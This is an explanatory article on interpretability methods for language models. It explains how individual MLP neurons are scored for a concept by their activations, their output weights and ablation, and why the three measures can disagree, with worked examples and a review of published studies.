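# Measuring how strongly neurons encode a concept, and testing whether the scores reflect causes

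## Neurons, concepts and three meanings of a strong association

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies how the numbers inside such a network produce its output. One of its oldest methods is to score each of the network's individual units, called neurons, for its association with a concept such as the French language, grammatical plurals or anger. Researchers rank neurons by these scores to look for where a model stores a piece of knowledge, and sometimes to decide which parts of the model to switch off.

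A neuron might have a high association score for French because it is active whenever the text is in French, because its output makes French words more likely, or because the model stops producing French when the neuron is disabled. These three properties require different measurements, and any one of them can hold without the other two.

### How a neuron reads and writes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position. Each vector begins as an encoding of its token, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it as a communication channel because it does no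 processing itself. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

In a plain MLP each neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, both as long as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which comes out large when the stream points the same way as the weights. It then adds a constant and applies a nonlinearity σ:

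$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x} + b)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step called normalisation, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero; GELU and Swish are smoother relatives. The neuron adds $a \, w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, so a block of $n$ neurons adds

$$\text{MLP}(\hat{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, w_{\text{out},i} + b_{\text{out}}$$

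Training fixes the direction in which a neuron writes. The neuron's activation, which is how much of that direction it adds, varies from token to token.

Many recent models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot \hat{x}) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

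(Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish.) Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, found that gated versions predicted somewhat better than plain ones, but did not explain why. A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron can have a large negative activation, in which case it subtracts a multiple of its output weights from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the sign of the activation but leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Anyone computing scores therefore has to look at the output weights to interpret the sign of a gated neuron's activation.

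"Neuron" here means one hidden unit of an MLP block, measured after the nonlinearity and before the output weights. The point of measurement matters. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest sets of units that could reproduce a model's subject-verb agreement, and needed about 100 times fewer units when they measured at this point than when they used the entries of the block's output vector. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a computational role that single entries of the output vector lack. Other authors use the word more loosely, so it helps to check each paper's definition before comparing numbers. In Antverg and Belinkov (2021), *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, the "neurons" are the 768 entries of a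 word's representation. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, count the gate value on its own as a neuron, and also count attention units.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the model compares the final residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. These vectors form the unembedding matrix, and the dot product for a token $v$ is that token's logit:

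$$\text{logit}(v) = u_v \cdot \hat{r}$$

where $u_v$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\hat{r}$ the final stream after normalisation. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates all the logits and divides each by their total. A single logit is therefore hard to interpret, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability at all. The difference between two logits is better behaved: it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 2, the model rates "Paris" about 7.4 times as likely.

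The final stream is a sum of everything that the token's encoding, the attention layers and the neurons put into it. It would be convenient if the logit were a plain sum too, one term for each contributor. Normalisation gets in the way. The common RMSNorm version divides the stream by its own typical size,

$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

with $d$ the length of the vector and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant, and then usually multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The older layer normalisation subtracts the average as well. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so the same neuron with the same activation moves a logit less when other components have written more. On one fixed input the divisor is just a number, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, follow the usual practice of treating it as a constant and absorbing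 the rest of the operation into neighbouring weights. That is fine for bookkeeping. It stops being exact as soon as somebody changes an activation, because the divisor then changes too.

### What can count as a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. This definition is too abstract to compute a score from, so researchers have to replace the concept with something more concrete. Studies of nominally the same concept often differ in the replacement they choose.

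A concept can be defined as a labelled property of inputs, using a set of texts that have the property, such as French texts, and a set that don't. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses this kind of definition for programming constructs. Measuring a concept such as the `for` loop then requires prompts that contain it and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one number for each neuron. A concept can also be defined as a set of output words, such as French words, or just "Paris". The third option is a direction, a vector in the residual stream that stands for the concept. It can be the unembedding vector of a word or the difference between two such vectors, as in "Paris" minus "Rome". This definition assumes that the model represents the concept along a straight line, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation in some settings and not a general law.

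A neuron can also encode more than one concept. The field calls a neuron polysemantic when several apparently unrelated concepts activate it strongly and its activation affects behaviour connected with each of them. A high score for French is therefore no evidence that the same neuron scores low for legal boilerplate. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. But superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even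 though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Responding, writing and mattering

Three questions need separate answers.

- Does the neuron respond to the concept? That is, does its activation differ between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it?
- Does the neuron write the concept? That is, do its activation and output weights together push the residual stream along the concept direction?
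- Does behaviour depend on the neuron? That is, does the model's output change when somebody alters the activation?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model assigns "Paris" a logit 5.0 higher than "Rome". A researcher examines three neurons by comparing this prompt with the same prompt about Italy. Neurons A and C are active at the country's name and neuron B at the final word. To keep the arithmetic simple, the final normalisation divides by 1.

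| Neuron | Activation, France | Activation, Italy | Output weights · ("Paris" − "Rome") | Drop in the 5.0 lead when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Neuron A detects France very well, but the answer hardly depends on it. Neuron B pushes towards "Paris" by 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 logits, but it does the same for Italy, and when the researcher removes it, a later layer compensates for nearly all of the loss. Neuron C writes a signal that later attention layers use to find the country's name. Without it the correct answer loses most of its lead, even though the neuron neither distinguishes France from Italy nor writes anything about Paris. Each of the three usual ways of ranking neurons would put a different one of these first.

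The same splits occur in real models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) studied features, a term it uses for both single neurons and directions found by a second trained network. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature makes sense only when the two topics are combined, as in trade wars and bidding wars. Across four models, descriptions drawn from activating inputs better predicted what would activate a feature, while descriptions drawn from outputs better predicted its effect on the text, often by wide margins.

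A neuron's response to a concept and its effect on the output can have opposite signs. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, neurons tended to add more of the direction they detected, while in later layers they tended to remove it. A late neuron that is strongly active when the model is about to say "review" may well be making that word less likely. Some neurons also detect one concept and write a related one, such as detecting Ireland and writing Dublin. Whether such a neuron is "about" Ireland depends on whether one is asking what it detects or what it writes.

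To test the link to behaviour, Antverg and Belinkov ranked the entries of word representations by how well they encoded grammatical properties such as number and gender, then altered the top-ranked entries to see whether the model's predictions changed. The information that was encoded overlapped only partly with the information the model used. A simple ranking by difference in average values did not do especially well at choosing entries for training a classifier, but the model used the entries it chose more than those chosen by the two classifier-based rankings. These entries were not MLP neurons and the models were small by current standards, but a high encoding score clearly does not measure how much a model uses an entry.

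### Outcomes, effects and reference values

To test whether behaviour depends on a neuron, we have to choose a specific behaviour and an outcome measure, which is a number that represents it. The outcome measure is usually a logit difference. For example, Arora and colleagues give the model "The parents" and take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

The neuron's total effect is the change in the outcome measure when its activation changes and all later components respond as they normally would. Its direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds every later component's output (and, strictly, the final normalisation divisor) at its original value, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the final stream differs. In the invented case, neuron B has a direct effect of 1.5 and a total effect of 0.1, while neuron C has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 4.0. C's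 direct effect has to be zero because the neuron is active at the word "France", the prediction happens at the word "is", and only attention can carry information from one to the other.

Both effects compare the neuron's activation with a reference value, and three choices are common. Zero is the simplest, though it may put the network in a state that it never enters on real text. The neuron's mean over a dataset reduces this problem. The third is the neuron's value on a counterfactual input, a prompt that differs only in the respect under study. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind on verb agreement, in which researchers gave a neuron the activation it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular. Replacing an activation with any of these values is ablation, although many papers reserve that word for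 zero and the mean and call the counterfactual version activation patching.

An effect quoted without its reference value is close to meaningless, because changing the reference can change the effect a great deal. If neuron B averages 2.8 over ordinary text, its direct effect is 1.5 against zero, 0.1 against its mean, and 0 against the Italy prompt, because its activation is the same on both prompts. Neuron C's total effect of 4.0 also drops to 0 against the Italy prompt. The model needs C to find a country, but C doesn't affect which country it finds.

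### Why intervene, and why anyone settles for less

A neuron that is active almost every time a chatbot refuses a request may not help produce the refusals. An earlier layer might detect mentions of weapons, for example, and drive both the neuron and the refusal by separate routes. The neuron would then predict refusals without contributing to them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the activations of a whole layer, and it applies equally to a single neuron. More observations of the same kind can't show whether the neuron causes refusals, because the correlation would be the same either way.

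Ablation can tell the two apart. The experimenter sets the neuron's activation directly, so its usual inputs no longer determine it, and leaves the prompt and everything upstream unchanged. If the outcome changes, the change must have come through that neuron. This supports a fairly narrow claim, that altering this neuron in this way changes refusal on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that one has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold on unfamiliar attacks. A sound experiment also needs controls, such as ablating randomly chosen neurons.

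The number of neurons makes it difficult to skip the scores and ablate every neuron in turn. Yamamoto and colleagues count 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,333,248 in Gemma-3-27B, and neither is a large model now. Testing each Llama neuron on 1,000 prompts takes about 459 million runs, or 53 days at 100 runs a second, for one outcome measure and one reference value. Detecting neurons that back each other up, as with B, would require testing roughly 105 billion pairs.

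A score built from activations and weights covers every neuron at once and needs only one ordinary run per prompt; a score built from gradients also needs a backward pass. Researchers therefore mostly score every neuron and ablate only a shortlist. Yamamoto and colleagues used this approach to look for neurons involved in knowledge of different cultures. Every question in their benchmark named a country, so they wrote extra reading exercises that had country names as answers but required no cultural knowledge, and discarded the neurons that scored highest on those. The remaining neurons made up under 1 percent of the units they had counted. Suppressing these neurons cut performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30 percent and left performance on general language tests largely unaffected.

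## Choosing concept examples and scoring neurons by how they respond

Scoring neurons by their activations alone is the least compute-intensive way to draw up a shortlist. A researcher runs the model on inputs with the concept and inputs without it, records every neuron's activation, and measures how well each neuron's activation separates the two sets. This tests only whether a neuron responds to the concept, and it is a poor test even of that unless the two sets differ in little besides the concept.

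### Choosing the inputs

If the French examples come from novels and the English ones from encyclopedia articles, a neuron that detects dialogue will get a high score for French. Using translations of the same passages solves that problem, but contrasting examples for other concepts take more thought. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), Kadir, Hossain and colleagues studied how models copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. Their main prompts contain a record and ask for one of its fields. Some contrasting prompts keep the record but ask for the website's category, so a neuron that only detects records will be active on both. Others keep the record and ask what "IP" stands for, and the rest have no record and ask for a sum.

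They also asked the original question with no record in the prompt. A classifier that read 20 attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) had made very few mistakes on held-out prompts, but it flagged all of these questions in all five models. The classifier was therefore reacting at least partly to the wording of the question.

A common problem is that a neuron for a single word can look like a neuron for a topic, as when most of the examples about finance contain "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares different senses of the same word, such as "match" or "light", to find neurons that respond to the sense. In GPT-2, ablating neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that did not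 distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17 respectively. So a careful contrast can find neurons with a small but specific effect. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating the selective neurons changed the overall predictions three to five times as much as ablating the others, but in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

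Some concepts occur together in the data, so a score for one may partly reflect another. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise skin cancers, then tested it on photographs with a microscope lens pasted in. The classifier had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. But as they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's score from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) rose to as much as 12 percent of the total across 18 concepts. Their method, which scores each concept after accounting for the others, kept the lens below 1 percent in the last two layers. These scores were for whole layers of an image model, but correlation can distort a single neuron's score in the same way. An easy check is to recompute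 the score within groups of inputs where the suspect concept is constant, for example among formal texts only.

### Choosing the token and splitting the data

Most scores need one number per input, so a researcher has to choose one token or combine the values from several, and this choice can determine the result. In the invented example about capitals, neurons A and C are active at the country's name, so a researcher who measured only the final word would conclude that neither responds to anything. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a brief response. Taking the maximum favours long texts, which have more chances to produce a high value, so the texts in the two sets should then be similar in length. If every prompt ends with the same instruction, a researcher can measure at the last token and know that the token itself doesn't explain a difference between the sets.

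The examples used to pick neurons shouldn't also be used to measure how selective those neurons are. Suppose a model has 458,752 neurons, none related to the concept, and a researcher uses 20 examples with the concept and 20 without. If activations are independent and roughly normal, the best neuron's average activations on the two sets will differ by about 1.7 standard deviations by chance. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect in 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a difference of about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to select them and about 2 on new ones. Several concepts did worse on the new examples than made-up concepts did. Near-duplicates, such as prompts that share a template, should all go in either the selection set or the test set, or the test will be too easy.

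### Five response scores

A neuron's average activation is $\mu_1$ on inputs with the concept and $\mu_0$ on inputs without it. Its standard deviation within the sets is $\sigma$, and the label $Y$ marks which set an input belongs to.

| Score | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ | How much the activation varies within each set |
| Standardised difference ($d'$) | $(\mu_1 - \mu_0)/\sigma$ | The shape of the two distributions |
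| AUROC | $P(a_1 > a_0)$ for one random input from each set, counting ties as half | The size of the gap, and how common the concept is |
| Information gain | $H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b)$ over bins $b$ of activation | Whether the concept raises or lowers the activation |
| Probe weight | $\lvert w_i \rvert$ in a linear classifier trained on many neurons | How well the neuron does alone |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance, 1 for perfect separation, and below 0.5 for a neuron that is less active when the concept is present. In the formula for information gain, $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the label in bits. Entropy starts at 1 bit if the sets are equally large, and information gain is how much it falls once we know the activation's bin. The score depends on the choice of bins, and with few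 examples per bin, chance alone makes it positive.

Take a neuron with an average activation of 2 on French text and 1 on other text, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The difference in means is 1 and the standardised difference is 1/0.5 = 2. For the AUROC, draw one input of each kind. The gap between their activations has mean 1 and standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the French input wins with probability

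$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Information gain is about 0.37 bits with two bins divided at 1.5, and approaches 0.49 bits as the bins get finer.

The neuron could be a poor detector in practice despite its AUROC of 0.92. A threshold of 1.5 catches 84 percent of French inputs and wrongly flags 16 percent of the others. If one input in a thousand is French, only about one in 190 flagged inputs is French. A neuron can also score low on both measures without ever producing a false positive. For example, a neuron that is silent on all English text and 95 percent of French text, but has an activation of 10 on the rest, has an AUROC of only 0.525 and a standardised difference of about 0.3.

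None of these numbers measures the neuron's effect on the output. If the example neuron's output weights were zero, it would add nothing to the residual stream, so ablating it could not change any prediction. Its standardised difference would still be 2 and its AUROC still 0.92. Reversing the sign of the output weights would turn a neuron that promotes French words into one that suppresses them, without changing the scores.

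### Scores that are too forgiving

A neuron that responds to Romance languages in general will get a high score for French, and some measures barely lower the score for this mismatch. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of measuring how well a concept describes a neuron. They started from a correct concept and made it too specific, by deleting half of its labels at random, or too general, by adding labels. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed this test. Difference in means and AUROC failed, as did the common practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most.

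Suppose 1 percent of inputs have the concept, and half of those are mislabelled as negatives. They make up so little of the negative set that they hardly change its average activation. For the example neuron, the difference in means falls only from 1.000 to 0.995 and the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.919, but the correlation between activation and label drops from 0.20 to 0.14. Because a small group of negatives that activate the neuron barely lowers AUROC, anyone who ranks neurons by it should add many examples of the concept's close relatives, here Italian and Spanish, to the negative set.

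Scores also differ in the kinds of response they can detect. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by linear correlation with the size of a number in the text, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell with the number. A more flexible criterion, which fitted a curve, found hundreds to thousands of neurons in every model that peaked at an intermediate value. Published claims that a model encodes numbers in one way or the other may thus reflect the score. The same goes for Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who used a class selectivity index:

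$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the class that activates the unit most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all other classes. For ReLU units, the index runs from 0 to 1. It is not meaningful for gated neurons because their averages can be negative. For example, averages of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a selectivity of 9.

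### The trouble with probes

A probe uses many neurons at once, which helps when no single neuron encodes the concept, but its weights are hard to interpret as scores for individual neurons. If two neurons always have the same activation, the classifier can divide the weight between them or give it all to one. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the training penalty affects this choice. Penalising the absolute size of the weights (lasso) pushes most of them to zero and leaves a few specialised neurons, while penalising their squares (ridge) keeps groups of correlated neurons. Rescaling a neuron's activation also changes its weight, unless the researcher standardises activations first.

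Researchers usually validate such a ranking by training a classifier on only the top neurons and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this mixes up the quality of the classifier and the quality of the ranking. They tested two kinds of classifier with three rankings, and with reversed and random orderings, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual model. In almost half of the combinations, good rankings outperformed random ones and random ones outperformed reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The classifier that often did better, which assumes normally distributed activations, was also prone to memorising each word's label. They detected this by giving words random labels and checking how well it learned them.

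Fan and colleagues found that a classifier can be accurate even with randomly chosen neurons, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a ranking is good. With 30 randomly chosen neurons out of the 768 in a layer of BERT, an older language model, a classifier identified parts of speech with 81 percent accuracy, and with 100 it reached 92 percent. With the same numbers of neurons chosen by the best ranking, it reached 95 and 98 percent. They suggest trusting neurons that several ranking methods agree on, and found that the best methods shared more than 60 percent of their top neurons. But all of these methods use the same activations and labels, so a flaw in the examples can bias them all in the same way.

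A model may also ignore information that a probe can decode, as Antverg and Belinkov found when they altered the top-ranked entries. In most of their tests, they could set about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 to zero without changing the output. Moving entries towards their average for the opposite grammatical value had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 entries made the model predict the right word with the wrong gender 37 percent of the time, against 0 percent when they zeroed the same 50, so entries that look unused under one intervention can matter under another. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 entries chosen by the difference-in-means ranking produced the right word with the wrong number in 40 percent of cases, while shifting 140 chosen by the normal-distribution classifier's ranking did so in 16 percent.

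### Does selectivity predict importance?

Researchers first argued about this over image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which is closely related to information gain, gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units might even harm the network.

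Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Across units, selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the loss in the worst-hit class well. The second result seems more useful for scoring neurons for a concept, since it compares selectivity with the behaviour it ought to affect.

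Later work tested whether networks need selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training and found that networks could do without it, and that reducing it made them more robust to corrupted images. This doesn't show whether a selective unit matters in a network that already has one, which is what we want to know when we score neurons.

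Results in language models are just as mixed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined neurons selective for the roles words play in a sentence. Ablating neurons for "Time" lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, for that role by 2.4 to 4.9 percent at every model size. But ablating neurons for "Agent", the one who performs an action, raised F1 for that role by 14.4 percent in the medium-sized model. These figures come from single training runs, though the pattern for "Agent" also appeared in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia. Wu and colleagues instead forced the most selective single neurons to be active, which made the output worse without producing the concept. Adding a direction that spans many units did produce it.

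### Two comparisons from 2026

Kadir and colleagues compared a ranking of neurons by response with a ranking by ablation effect. Their "neurons" are single dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. The response ranking used each dimension's information gain, computed with eight bins, for telling record questions from arithmetic questions. The ablation ranking used how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell when they set the dimension to zero. The two rankings put the same dimension first in one of five models. In three others, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads.

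Agreement on first place is a strict test, since two rankings can be similar overall and still differ on first place. Information gain also used only the last token, while the ablation acted at every token. And it used the loosest of the contrasts, in which the arithmetic prompts contain no record. These differences may explain some of the disagreement.

Their results on new data are harder to dismiss. On prompts like those used for selection, a classifier that read only the top dimension from the ablation ranking had an AUROC of at least 0.969 in four models. In the fifth, the AUROC was 0.665, about the same as for a random dimension. They then tested these single-dimension classifiers, without retraining, on 500 network records from another source and 500 trivia questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.285 to 0.866, and in three models it was below 0.5, worse than guessing. Classifiers that read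 the whole selected heads stayed at 0.971 or above. A response score for a single unit can be nearly perfect on held-out examples and still fail on a different dataset.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared how changing neurons affects a probe with how it affects the generated text. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which of five traits each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire describes, so the concept is the topic of a statement rather than a personality the model displays. They scored every MLP unit, using its value just before the nonlinearity, by average precision, which is high when statements about a trait rank above the others. Then they set the top 30 percent of units for a target trait to very high values and those for the correct trait to very low values.

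In layer 16, this switched a probe's prediction to the target trait in up to about 80 percent of cases. When the researchers changed units across the whole model, the generated answer switched to the target in at most about 50 percent of cases, and some answers switched to a third trait. When they changed only layer 16, the generated answer hardly ever switched to the target. The probe's prediction is easy to change because the probe reads the residual stream right where the altered units write to it, whereas the answer depends on everything the later layers do. The study also provides little evidence about individual neurons, because 30 percent of this model's neurons is roughly 138,000. The paper describes no separate set of statements for choosing the units, and there were only 60 statements in total.

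### Tying a concept to a range of activation

Selecting whole neurons runs into polysemanticity. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that in GPT-2 the top 30 percent of neurons for positive film reviews and for negative ones overlapped by more than 60 percent. They propose NeuronLens, a method that assigns a concept to a range of a neuron's activation:

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

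with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed on examples of the concept. If the activations are normal, the range covers nearly 99 percent of them. A neuron might then stand for sport at activations around 1 and for business at activations around 4.

To test this, they tried to remove a model's ability to classify one category of text without affecting the others. They took the neurons with the largest average activations for the category (50 percent of a layer in GPT-2, 30 percent in Llama-3.2-3B) and set them to zero, either always or only when the activation fell within the range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on news articles sorted into four topics (AG-News) and encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 (DBPedia).

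| Model and data | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Others, whole neuron | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges erased the target about as well and did less damage elsewhere. In the AG-News test on Llama, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 instead of to 12.8. But the damage to other categories in Llama was still enormous, so the ranges can hardly have isolated single concepts.

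The example neuron suggests why, since its range for French runs from 0.75 to 3.25 and 69 percent of its activations on other text fall inside. For the range to leave out 99 percent of them, the neuron's average activations on French and on other text would have to be nearly five standard deviations apart. For the most selective neurons that Wu and colleagues tested on new examples, the gap was about two. In Haider and colleagues' results for Llama on a dataset of emotions, 42 percent of the pairs of distributions overlapped by more than three quarters and only 4 percent by less than one quarter, which contradicts their description of the overlap between concepts as limited. They also use "neuron" to mean an entry of a layer's output vector, mostly from the second-to-last layer. The formula would need adapting for MLP neurons with a ReLU, because many of their activations are exactly zero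 and so can't follow a normal curve.

Three of the same researchers have since measured the overlap more carefully. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) scores how distinct a neuron's distributions for different concepts are, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully separate. The example neuron would get 0.70. The average neuron in Gemma-2-2B got between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets. Units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the activations so that few units are active at once, got between 0.43 and 0.71. The paper also replaces the all-or-nothing range with a gradual one, which multiplies each activation inside it by one minus the estimated probability that it came from the target concept. This would cut the example neuron's output by 88 percent at an activation of 2, and by half at 1.5, where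 French and other text are equally likely. This method raised perplexity the least of those compared.

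## Combining activations with weights to score what a neuron writes

Response scores leave out the output weights, so they can't separate a neuron that promotes French words from one that suppresses them. The weight-and-activation score distinguishes the two by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output weights and a concept direction. The result is the neuron's own contribution to the outcome measure, in logits.

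### Deriving the score

At the token where the model makes its prediction, the final residual stream is the sum of the token's encoding $e$, the attention blocks' outputs $h_k$, everything the neurons have written, and a constant $b$ that the blocks add on every input:

$$r = e + \sum_k h_k + \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i} + b$$

Let the outcome measure be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", so the concept direction is $d = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$. If the final normalisation divides by a fixed number $s$, the outcome splits up in the same way as the stream:

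$$\frac{d \cdot r}{s} = \frac{d \cdot e}{s} + \sum_k \frac{d \cdot h_k}{s} + \sum_i a_i\,\frac{w_{\text{out},i} \cdot d}{s} + \frac{d \cdot b}{s}$$

Each neuron has one term in this sum, and that term is its score:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i \times \frac{w_{\text{out},i} \cdot d}{s}$$

The second factor is the neuron's readout, the number of logits it adds to the outcome per unit of activation. When the direction comes from the unembedding, as it does here, researchers call the score direct logit attribution.

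To account for the rest of the normalisation, we multiply the entries of $d$ by the learned factors before taking the dot product. If the model also subtracts the stream's average, we subtract the average of each neuron's output weights from those weights. We have to record the divisor $s$ separately for each input. Not dividing by $s$ doesn't change the ranking on a single input, but inputs with a large $s$ would count too much in an average over many inputs.

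The score also implicitly uses zero as the reference value for the neuron's activation. Using a different reference value requires replacing $a_i$ with the activation minus that value.

The score also applies only at the position of the prediction, so a neuron active only at "France" in "The capital of France is" scores zero for the answer. Multiplying the neuron's activation at "France" by its readout instead gives its contribution to the prediction of the word right after "France".

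### Signs and sums

A positive score means that the neuron pushes towards the concept. A gated neuron with an activation of −3 and a readout of −0.5 has a score of +1.5. If we flip the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, the activation becomes 3 and the readout 0.5, so the score stays the same. If we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, the activation doubles and the readout halves, so neither the score nor the model's output changes. Activation alone is a poor basis for comparing neurons because it changes in both cases.

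Negative activations can matter even in plain MLPs. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022).

On a single input, the scores of all the neurons in a block add up to the block's contribution, apart from its constant term. The total is often small because large positive and negative scores cancel. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where an MLP block in a 24-layer GPT-2 made a word the top prediction and it stayed on top. Among the ten neurons that contributed most to the block's output, the highest score for that word averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9.

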